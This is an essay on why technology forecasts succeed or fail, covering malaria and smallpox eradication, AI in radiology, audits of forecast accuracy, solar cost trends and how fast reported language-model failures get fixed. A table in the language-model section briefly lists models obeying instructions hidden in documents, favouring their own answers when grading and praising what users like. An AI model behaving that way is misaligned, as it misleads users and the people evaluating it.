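Researchers had found mosquitoes resistant to DDT in Greece by 1951, four years before the malaria campaign began, and parasites resistant to chloroquine, the main drug, appeared around 1960. The planners knew about the resistant mosquitoes, so they aimed to work fast and eliminate the parasite from each country before resistance spread. This plan was reasonable where health services could reach every house, but the campaign hardly attempted it in most of tropical Africa, where malaria was worst.

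Early success also made the remaining work harder to sustain. Sri Lanka stopped most of its malaria spraying when cases had almost vanished, and by 1969 it again had about half a million cases a year. Malaria returns if control lapses while the parasite survives, whereas a chess program doesn't get worse when its developers stop working on it.

Smallpox, by contrast, was eradicated despite slow early progress. WHO adopted the goal in 1959 and intensified the effort in 1967, when the disease still infected more than ten million people a year. By then, the malaria campaign had damaged the reputation of eradication programmes. The microbiologist René Dubos predicted in 1965 that they would end up as "a curiosity item on library shelves". The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

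| Feature | Smallpox | Malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Only people | People and mosquitoes, and monkeys for some species |
| Vaccine | One dose protected people for years | None until the 2020s, and protection fades |
| Resistance | The virus did not escape the vaccine | Mosquitoes resisted DDT and parasites resisted drugs |
| Finding cases | Almost every patient had a visible rash | Many carriers have no symptoms |

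The vaccine was probably the main reason that smallpox was eradicated and malaria was not, because its protection lasted and the virus never adapted to it. Freeze-dried vaccine also survived tropical heat, so vaccinators could carry it to remote villages. They could recognize patients by sight, so they could vaccinate the people around each case instead of an entire country. Animal hosts explain less of the difference than people often suppose. Monkeys seriously hinder the eradication of yellow fever, but the two most common human malaria parasites spread almost entirely between people and mosquitoes.

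The more easily a disease spreads, the more complete control also has to be. If one case would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity or control, the disease dies out when people block more than 1 − 1/*R* of transmission. For smallpox, *R* was around 5, so blocking a little over 80% was enough. David Smith and colleagues (2007) estimated *R* for malaria in 121 African populations and found a median of about 115, which requires blocking more than 99%. Blocking 95% of transmission would have eradicated smallpox, but malaria would have continued in a population with the median *R*.

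The malaria campaign partly succeeded. Of the 143 countries that had malaria in 1950, 37 were free of it by 1978, and WHO certified Sri Lanka malaria-free in 2016. But the world still had an estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. An observer in 1969 would have been wrong to conclude that no country like Sri Lanka could get rid of malaria, and Dubos was wrong to treat all eradication programmes as alike.

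### Radiology

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students entered a neural network in a contest to recognize objects in photographs. It got 15% of the images wrong, compared with 26% for the next best entry, and within about three years other networks had cut the error rate below 5%. Medical scans are also images, and in 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

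Both periods have now passed, and radiologists are in short supply. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than in 2016, although it used AI widely. Among European Society of Radiology members who answered a 2024 survey, 48% were using AI, up from 20% in 2018.

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Researchers who timed radiologists at hospitals in Vancouver found that they spent about 36% of their working time interpreting images. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, perform procedures, supervise trainees and discuss results with other doctors. If AI did all of the interpretation, a department of 100 radiologists would still have work for 64. It would need all 100 again if the number of patients rose by 56%, and cheaper, faster scans can increase demand.

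Even reading X-rays was harder than the early tests suggested. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. They could identify which hospital system an image came from almost perfectly. Because pneumonia was more common in some places than others, this helped them predict it in training without relying on signs of the disease.

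Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked 180 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's predictions. The system alone was more accurate than about two thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The radiologists tended to give the predictions too little weight.

Hinton was closer to right about some narrower tasks. In Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to the usual method or to one in which AI decided which scans needed a second reader. The AI method required 44% fewer readings and detected 29% more cancers. Results from early 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The trial is strong evidence that AI can take over much of the reading in breast screening, though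 a radiologist still looked at every scan.

In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists together to interpret most scans within a few years, with the radiologists becoming much more efficient. This forecast is sensible, but quite different from his original advice to stop training radiologists. Training a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school, so if programmes had closed in 2016, a shortage would have begun in about 2021 and lasted for years after anyone noticed the mistake.

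### Sorting the obstacles

The forecasts failed for at least five different reasons, and more effort helps with some of them far more than with others.

| Obstacle | Example | What more effort can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A hard limit | Travel at the speed of light | Nothing beyond the limit |
| An adaptive opponent | Malaria | Progress that may be lost again |
| Cost | Supersonic airliners, electricity without a meter | A working product that few people can afford, unless the cost falls |
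| A task smaller than the job | Radiology | A better tool for part of the work |
| Only lateness | Chess | Success, after the date |

The obstacles often overlap. No law of physics prevents a rocket from going ten times faster, but with chemical fuel it would be impossibly heavy. An apparent cost problem can therefore be as firm as a hard limit until someone finds another kind of engine. Malaria adapted to the measures used against it and was also expensive to fight in places with few roads and clinics.

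Of the ways a forecast can fail, lateness is the hardest to recognize in advance. In 1980 a sceptic could have given any of several explanations for why computers had not yet mastered chess, but one beat the world champion 17 years later. Fusion may also turn out to be late, or it may work but cost too much, as Concorde did. The evidence in late 2026 doesn't settle which.

The other obstacles were easier to see, and in most cases someone had already pointed them out. Utility executives knew what share of an electricity bill went on fuel. Entomologists had found resistant mosquitoes before the eradication campaign began, and radiologists could have told Hinton how they spent their days. Even Newell wrote in 1955 that his proposed mechanisms for chess were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work. Several of these forecasts would have been corrected by asking the people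 who do the work instead of those who improve the technology. But expertise did not always prevent mistakes, since Dubos knew a great deal about infectious disease in 1965 and was still wrong about smallpox.

These cases can't show how often such forecasts fail, because people are more likely to remember spectacular mistakes than forecasts that came true. Suppose 1,000 experts each made a forecast after an early success, and half of them were right. If writers kept retelling one in ten of the failures but only one in a hundred of the successes, readers would know of 50 failures and five successes, and would think such forecasts fail 91% of the time instead of 50%.

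Famous mistakes by pessimists are an equally selective sample. In 1933, nine years before Fermi's reactor, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". A collection of such remarks would make sceptics look hopeless. To find out how often either side is right, researchers have to choose the forecasts before they know the outcomes, as systematic audits of forecasting try to do.

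## When extending a technology trend has worked

Several research teams have collected forecasts from old documents and checked the ones they could against what happened. Some of the forecasters did little more than extend a trend, so their results help to test the premise that whatever drove a technology's past gains will continue.

### Counting hits and misses

Carie Mullins and a team at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, audited technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), they found 2,279 forecasts in 300 documents and could determine the outcomes of 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess.

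*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine features of about 300 forecasts. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on numbers were more accurate than those based on judgment, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A prediction of an event in 20 years can be off by six years and still count, but a prediction of a fix within a year can be off by less than four months. Brin's 2012 forecast about driverless cars would fail this test, which allows it an error of a year and a half, because the suburban Phoenix service opened three years late.

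Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, on subjects from population to space technology. Of 761 usable forecasts, the team could settle 435, and 152 of those (35%) were successful. Depending on how the other 326 turned out, the success rate for all 761 could be anywhere from 20% to 63%.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used a more generous rule. They counted a forecast as entirely true if anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in even experimental use. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts and gave partial credit to those that were half right.

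An older audit covers 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, according to Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*

| Forecasts | Number checked | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, up to 10 years ahead | About 300, including the next row | Right date, within 30% of the period | 38–39% |
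| Technology, 11 or more years ahead | – | The same | 14% |
| Many subjects, 10 or more years ahead | 435 | The same | 35% |
| Innovations expected by 2000 | 100 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Military technology in 2020 | 81 | The technology existed, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success, since the weapon existed in 2020. Under the 30% rule it is a failure, because the weapon arrived 15 years early and the rule allows about seven. A working prototype is also a much lower standard than a reliable product. A prediction of driverless cars in 2020 would have counted as a success because they were running in a few suburbs of Phoenix.

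Kott and Perconti get an even higher figure, 89%, by counting as correct every forecast that pointed to an active and promising line of research. That standard is close to the modest claim that a technology will improve. People who expect a quick fix are claiming more, so the 30% rule is a better test of their forecasts, though a fix that comes early shouldn't count as a miss.

### What the audits leave out

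Forecasters often write too vaguely for anyone to score them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate they had to be. Mullins's team wrote a dictionary of such terms so that its analysts would at least interpret them the same way. Even so, 41% of the settled forecasts in the 2018 audit needed a moderate amount of interpretation or more. One of them predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type weapon by 1984, a description that already fit the bazooka, which dates from 1942.

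The auditors dropped the vaguest statements before scoring. Kott and Perconti also removed the hedges from the rest, so "possible, if research goes well" became an unqualified prediction. A promise that the next version will be "way smarter" would have been dropped, so the success rates don't cover promises of that kind.

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned the 2018 audit, warned against drawing major conclusions from it. The auditors had treated nearly every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. The auditors marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

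The comparison of methods is also less reliable than it looks. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and forecasts from experts 16%, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from one source, the 1964 report. Among the documents that used quantitative trends, success ranged from 20% for a UN report on agriculture to 68% for a NASA report on space. Forecasters use quantitative trends for subjects that have numerical data, and those subjects may be easier to predict by any method.

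Accuracy also did not fall for longer-range forecasts this time. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. This may be partly because the audit allowed larger errors for longer forecasts and included slow-moving subjects such as population.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A transcription developer is therefore probably more reliable when saying that the overlap problem can be solved than when naming the year. They also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which is surprising given how many predicted dates have been overoptimistic. But this kind of calculation leaves out the most overoptimistic forecasts, because an event that never happens has no date to compare with the predicted one.

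In the military audit, forecasts about sensing, computing and communications scored 0.87 on average, while forecasts about weapons, vehicles and armour scored 0.65. Albright had found a similar gap between subjects, with about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, and attributed it to long trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already visible in those fields in 1967.

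Forecasts of human-level AI had no such trend behind them. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 of them for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012). More than a third predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so the paper could not report a success rate, but the pattern suggests that the forecasters had little evidence on which to base their dates.

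### A method with known errors

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested one very simple forecasting method on old data to measure how wrong it was. They had cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past date, they used only the five most recent yearly changes in cost up to that date to forecast costs as far as 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

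Costs tend to fall by a percentage rather than by a fixed amount, so the method works with the logarithm of the cost, *y*. Each year,

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

where *μ* is the average yearly change (negative if the cost is falling) and *n*ₜ is a random shock with variance *K*². Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Nothing pulls the cost back to an old trend line after a shock. If a shortage raises the price this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price.

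To forecast *τ* years ahead, take today's value and add *τ* times the average change over the past *m* years. The result will be wrong for two reasons. There will be *τ* new shocks, whose variances add up to *τK*². The average itself is also only an estimate, with variance *K*²/*m*. Its error repeats in every forecast year, so it is multiplied by *τ* and its variance by *τ*². Together:

error variance = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

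| Years ahead (*τ*) | With 6 past changes | With 30 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 86.7 | 33.3 |

The units are *K*², the variance of one year's shock. A long record barely improves a forecast for next year, but it halves the variance of the error at ten years. A forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same record. This multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated *K*², by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which raises the ten-year figures to 44.4 and 14.3. A short record is therefore worse than the simple formula suggests.

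The real squared errors were about twice as large as this model predicts. Shocks tended to come in runs, with one bad year following another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, but forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias.

They also tried longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, and the forecast errors kept shrinking. This is some of the best evidence that the drivers of progress continue. If those drivers came and went every few years, forecasts based on a short, recent record would be more accurate than forecasts that included older data.

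Fast-improving technologies had bigger shocks. On the line that Farmer and Lafond fitted, the shock size *K* is about 0.06 for a technology whose cost falls by 5% a year and 0.40 for one whose cost falls by 39% a year. For a forecast based on six past changes, the simple formula gives a typical ten-year error of a factor of 1.35 for the slow technology and nearly 8 for the fast one. A short record of fast progress is therefore the weakest basis for a ten-year forecast.

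Someone predicting when a cost will cross a certain line could still reasonably prefer the fast technology, despite its noisier record. It covers a factor of 8 in about four years, while the slow one needs six years to cover its factor of 1.35.

These results come from technologies that turned out to improve. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because their costs showed no significant fall. They judged this from the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Technologies that failed before reaching the market have no price record. The method's good results are therefore a fair guide to established trends but are little help in predicting whether a new technology will have one.

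The method also doesn't explain why costs fall. An alternative, Wright's law, links cost to the total number of units produced instead of to time, and the two have forecast about equally well. When production grows by a steady percentage, they are nearly impossible to tell apart. Once production stops growing, Wright's law implies that costs will fall more slowly, and a forecaster who knows only the trend can't tell which forecast to believe.

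### Solar power

In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and by 2013 it cost $0.82. From 1980 to 2013 the price of solar modules fell by around 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond used those 33 years of data to extend the trend, and estimated a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Extending the trend in solar costs predicted the 2010s far better than the models that governments and climate researchers relied on. Rupert Way and colleagues, in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), collected 2,905 projections from such models of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year, which left it 80% lower after ten years, compared with 23% lower under the average projection.

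Experts had the same trouble with other energy technologies. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) took forecasts for six of them, made at various dates in the past, and compared them with costs in 2019. Some came from interviews with experts and some from simple models based on time or production. The models' medians were closer to the real costs, and their ranges included the real cost much more often. But almost every technology improved faster than either the experts or the models had expected, so on these technologies trend extrapolation was too pessimistic as well. (Way worked on both studies and Farmer on the first, so these are not independent tests of their approach.)

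Experts have sometimes been too optimistic about energy. For several decades, their forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. Checking past costs would have improved forecasts for both solar and nuclear power, since solar had been getting cheaper for years while nuclear had not.

Extending a trend in solar power could also go badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond noted that if past growth continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. According to the think tank Ember, solar's share of electricity in 2024 was about 7%, and electricity is only part of the energy people use. The extended trend was far too fast, although the agency's scenario looks too slow. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production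 strays from exponential growth more readily than cost does, and that they had no good error estimates for production.

### Why the data don't show the ceiling

Solar's share can't keep doubling, because no energy source can supply more than 100%. Growth of this kind usually levels off along an S-curve. The most common formula is the logistic curve,

*y* = *L* / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *L* is the ceiling, *r* the early growth rate and *t*₀ the time when growth reaches half the ceiling. Long before *t*₀, the curve is almost the same as the exponential *Le*^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)). The shortfall, as a share of the exponential, equals the share of the ceiling that growth has already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the S-curve is 1% below the exponential, and at 10% it is 10% below.

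The table compares an invented quantity that doubles every year with two S-curves that start out the same way.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |

If the measurements are only accurate to within 10%, nobody can tell the three apart in year 6, but by year 12 the highest is five times the lowest. Fitting an S-curve to the first six years doesn't solve this, because very different ceilings fit the data about equally well. The ceiling has to come from other knowledge, such as the rocket equation or the fact that a test score cannot exceed 100%.

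Because of the same ignorance, people should be cautious about announcing that a technology has reached its limit. Solar module prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s, when a silicon shortage kept them up. They then fell faster than before, though people could easily have mistaken the earlier stall for the top of an S-curve. One slow year is weak evidence of a ceiling when yearly shocks are large, and they are largest in the technologies that improve fastest.

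### From a trend to a particular failure

Solar modules have become thousands of times cheaper in a long-running price decline, but they still produce nothing at night. No one could have used that decline to predict when solar power would be available after dark, because that depends on batteries and other storage, which have their own costs.

Extending a trend can predict when a failure will end if the failure is only that a measured quantity, such as price, hasn't yet reached the needed level. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival energy source that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and on average gets no cheaper. If the price of solar modules falls by 10% a year, it takes ln 3 / 0.10, or about 11 years, to fall to a third, so solar would match the rival's price in about 2024.

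Even here, the date is much less certain than it sounds, because it is only the year when solar has an even chance of being cheaper than its rival. If the rival's price never changes, the formula gives solar a 72% chance of being cheaper by 2030, and the chance doesn't reach 90% until about 2045. A developer who extends a trend to predict when a technology will reach a given threshold is, at best, naming a year with even odds.

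Most failures are less closely linked to the measured quantity. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has grown steadily, but an agent that can complete week-long tasks may still invent a citation. To predict fewer invented citations from this trend, a forecaster needs evidence that task length and citation accuracy have improved together, or a reason to expect that they will. Without either, it is better to measure how often agents invent citations and extend that record, however short it is.

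### Tasks that AI can't do yet

If a system has never managed a task, there is no record of progress on it to extend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI already does at some minimal level. For tasks it can't do, or does very poorly, Erdil recommends reasoning about their difficulty, for instance from the computing power of the human brain and the amount of training data available.

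Erdil also claims that forecasters who rely on extrapolation alone will dramatically underestimate AI, because most of its future economic value lies in tasks it cannot yet do. In 2013 the researchers Frey and Osborne assumed that computers would do well only where a programmer could specify the rules. A few years later, some economists described AI as a cheap way of making predictions. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do omitted programming, mathematics and answering questions, all of which had become important by 2025.

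Erdil's main recent target is the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI would raise output by about 0.7% in ten years. Acemoglu assumes that language models could affect about 20% of tasks and that automating 23% of those would be profitable, or 4.6% of all tasks. Cutting the cost of those tasks by about 15% would raise output by roughly 0.8%. Erdil thinks this estimate is reasonable for better versions of the same models, but not for systems that can do new things. The ten years are not up, so the forecast can't yet be counted as a failure.

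These examples support Erdil's claim less well than they seem to. Frey and Osborne assumed that future computers would resemble current ones rather than extending a trend, and the other descriptions do the same. The examples show that people underestimate AI when they judge it by its present abilities, which is a version of the opposite error from trusting a trend too much. A properly extended trend would have given no prediction about whether AI could program.

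Forecasters did well when they had an existing score to start from. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were close on most benchmarks and clearly too low on one. This fits the first half of Erdil's argument and only slightly supports the idea that such forecasts tend to be too low.

Erdil argued in March 2025 that scientific reasoning should be relatively exposed to automation, because evolution had not given people especially efficient ways of doing it, as it had for seeing and moving. Anyone who forecast progress in mathematics by extending the past rate at which mathematicians resolved conjectures would have been badly wrong about 2026, when AI produced a wave of results.

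But reasoning about difficulty also has a mixed record. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus reasoned about what computers would need and were too pessimistic. Simon's prediction about chess was 30 years too early, though he had thought as hard as anyone about how people solve problems. Nobody has tested this method on thousands of old forecasts, so it has no error estimates like those for technology costs.

Erdil's own estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Erdil treats a good enough learning algorithm as the missing ingredient for human-level AI. Finding one might take as little as the computing already spent, put at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, or as much as 10⁴⁵, a generous limit on what evolution could have used. Erdil treats each tenfold step in between as equally likely to be enough. If total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 to 19 steps, a 16% to 20%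 chance. Erdil halves this to about 10% to allow for errors in the model. With an upper limit of 10³⁵, the chance before halving would be 33% to 60%. Erdil considers 10% too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing, but doesn't say by how much.

The human brain is better evidence about whether a task is possible than about when a machine will do it. People at a noisy party can often follow one voice among several, so no law of nature prevents a transcription system from doing the same. That is a good reason to doubt that the system's failure is permanent, but it gives a customer no reason to expect the next version to fix it. If the current system already gets some of the overlapped words right, the customer can learn more from counting them again next year than from the comparison with people.

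## Language models: which reported failures were fixed

In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University took 50 widely cited findings about large language models (LLMs) and repeated the original tests on newer models. Most of the findings were about failures or biases.

### Fifty findings, tested again

The findings come from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. Queen and Zou ran each test on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line of the effect against release date. They called a finding expired if the effect on the trend line at the end of September 2026 was a fifth or less of the effect in the original paper.

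| Result by September 2026 | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text, inventing citations |
| Weakened | 17 | Inventing software packages, hallucinating on specialist subjects, obeying instructions hidden in a document |
| Persisted | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | Preferring one's own answers when grading, praising what the user likes, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

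Invented citations are the clearest example of a failure that was fixed. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented citations, though some other models still invent them. A finding can expire before the error rate reaches zero. Even a fifth of the original rate would be 11%, which is still terrible for a literature review. People will go on finding the old errors for years. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 hallucinated citations.

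The Russian press also covered the study, in Vladimir Gubailovsky's article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"). Gubailovsky puts the average lifetime of an effect at about 16 months. That average can only cover the 22 findings that expired, so it doesn't show that half of all reported failures are gone in 16 months. The other 28 had not expired by September 2026, and the newest of them had been in print for less than a year.

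A chart in the same article shows about 60% of the failures still visible after two years. The chart is credited to an AI model, so the figure is only a rough guide. If a constant share of the remaining failures disappears each year, half are gone after about 2.7 years. Someone who expects a newly reported failure to vanish within two years would be right about two times in five. Individual cases vary widely. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers reported the problem, while a stereotype of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

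These failures may not be typical. Developers are more likely to know about a widely cited failure, and so to work on it. The original papers often include their prompts, so newer models may have been trained on the questions. A model that can count the letters in "strawberry", the most famous example, may still miscount them in a less famous word. Striking results also attract more citations, and some are striking partly by luck, so the average effect would probably shrink a little on a second test even if the models hadn't changed. I doubt luck explains a fall from 55% to almost nothing.

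Much of the published evidence about language models is old when it appears. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models. In those from 2026, the median model had been out for 531 days, or about 17 months, and more than two thirds of the publications tested models at least a year old. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of a paper from April 2026 that compared doctoral students with "generative AI" and found the students better at some kinds of question. The AI was GPT-4o, from 2024. The result may be sound for GPT-4o, but readers learn little from it about what AI can do now. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist quoted in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), says that someone else's new system can invalidate a result the week after the result appears.

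### Bergstrom and West's list

Bergstrom and West probably wrote their lesson on the first-step fallacy around January 2025, since it includes a web search from 6 January that year. They define the fallacy as the idea that surprising recent progress makes even greater progress in the near future "inevitable". That reasoning is certainly fallacious, but a person can expect more progress without thinking it inevitable. The lesson is more useful as a test of whether the things they doubted came true, because it names particular failures and limits.

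| What Bergstrom and West doubted or predicted | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models will learn to do mathematics | They did |
| Models will write good scientific papers | They do in mathematics, with less evidence elsewhere |
| Researchers will fix hallucinations | Much improved, and still common in some uses |
| A shortage of human writing to train on will soon cause serious problems | It has not stopped progress |
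| A narrow model will probably beat a general one at a specific task | Wrong for mathematics |
| Rare situations will stay difficult or impossible | Partly right |

Progress in mathematics far exceeded most optimists' forecasts. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). According to the hypothesis, the zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, apart from some that are easy to describe. The hypothesis matters because the position of the zeros determines how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution.

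The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions. A 76,000-line version followed within the week, which Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but has said that Claude was far ahead of him near the end. The same wave of results also settled many other well-known problems.

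Scientific papers are harder to score because their quality is a matter of opinion. OpenAI's papers on 372 open problems contain new mathematics, and the quality of a mathematics paper depends mostly on its proof. In experimental science, someone also has to run the experiment and notice when it has gone wrong. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its system to a workshop at a machine learning conference. One scored well enough for acceptance, though workshops have lower standards than the main conference.

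Bergstrom and West expected human writing to run out, after which models would have to learn from other models' output. They compare this to photocopying a page of *The Hobbit*, then copying the copy, until nothing is legible. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that models do get worse over several generations if each learns from the output of the one before. But *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) found that the collapse is prevented when the artificial data is added to the original data instead of replacing it.

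Developers also found a kind of artificial data that doesn't work like a photocopy. They give a model problems whose answers a program can check, let it try many times, and train it on what worked. A proof that passes the check is correct no matter who or what wrote it. So Bergstrom and West may have been right that one driver of progress was running out, and still wrong about the consequence, because developers had another. People who extend a trend usually can't name the next driver in advance, and this makes their forecast look weaker than it is. (It isn't always weaker. Nothing replaced chemical rockets.)

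Bergstrom and West also advised readers to look for a model trained specifically for the task. That was sensible in 2024, when Google's specialized systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but general-purpose language models reached gold-medal standard a year later.

They were more accurate about rare situations. They quote the writer Ted Chiang on self-driving cars that crash into an overturned truck because overturned trucks rarely appear in the training data. Waymo's trouble with dark traffic lights and school buses fits this explanation, but its cars still have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Rare situations have proved difficult to handle, but it looks doubtful that handling them is impossible.

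Dario Amodei's forecast for 2026 or 2027, which opens their lesson, still has a year to run.

### A bet about pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon learn to combine the parts of a scene correctly. The best-known generator at the time, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, made attractive pictures but tended to mix up who was holding or wearing what. Alexander explained his side in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* (2022), whose title fairly summarizes the reasoning that leads people to expect a quick fix.

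They agreed on five prompts, such as one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. A model had to get at least three of the five completely right by June 2025, with ten attempts at each.

Alexander claimed victory after only three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. But Imagen's operators did not allow pictures of people, so he had substituted robots, and many readers also thought some details were wrong. He withdrew the claim. OpenAI released a much better image generator in March 2025, and Alexander won the bet with its pictures, as he describes in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

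The terms were well suited to settling an argument because they fixed the prompts, the date and the pass mark, but they also made the test easier than it sounds. Suppose a generator gets any one picture right only 15% of the time. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, and its chance of managing this for at least three of the five prompts, which would win Alexander the bet, is about 94%. The generator that did win was much better than this, but the bet tested whether a machine could do the task at all and was a weak test of reliability.

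It is also unclear whether greater size fixed the errors, because the design changed too. DALL-E 2 used a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture. OpenAI describes the 2025 generator as part of its language model, which produces an image piece by piece, much as it produces text. Alexander was right about the date, which was harder to predict, but a sceptic who had said that the old design would never succeed could still claim to have been partly right.

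### Lists of silly answers

The bet grew partly out of an argument about lists of language models' failures. In January 2020 Gary Marcus published examples of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, failing at simple questions. When he described six frogs on a log, with two leaving and three joining, GPT-2 put the new total at seventeen. That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list for its successor in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. One prompt described somebody adding a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinking it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

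Alexander re-ran questions from these lists in 2022 and found that newer models answered many of them correctly. He concluded that a list of failures mostly shows what the next model will fix. Marcus replied that OpenAI could have trained on the questions, which had been public for two years, and that anyone could still produce new failures with a little effort.

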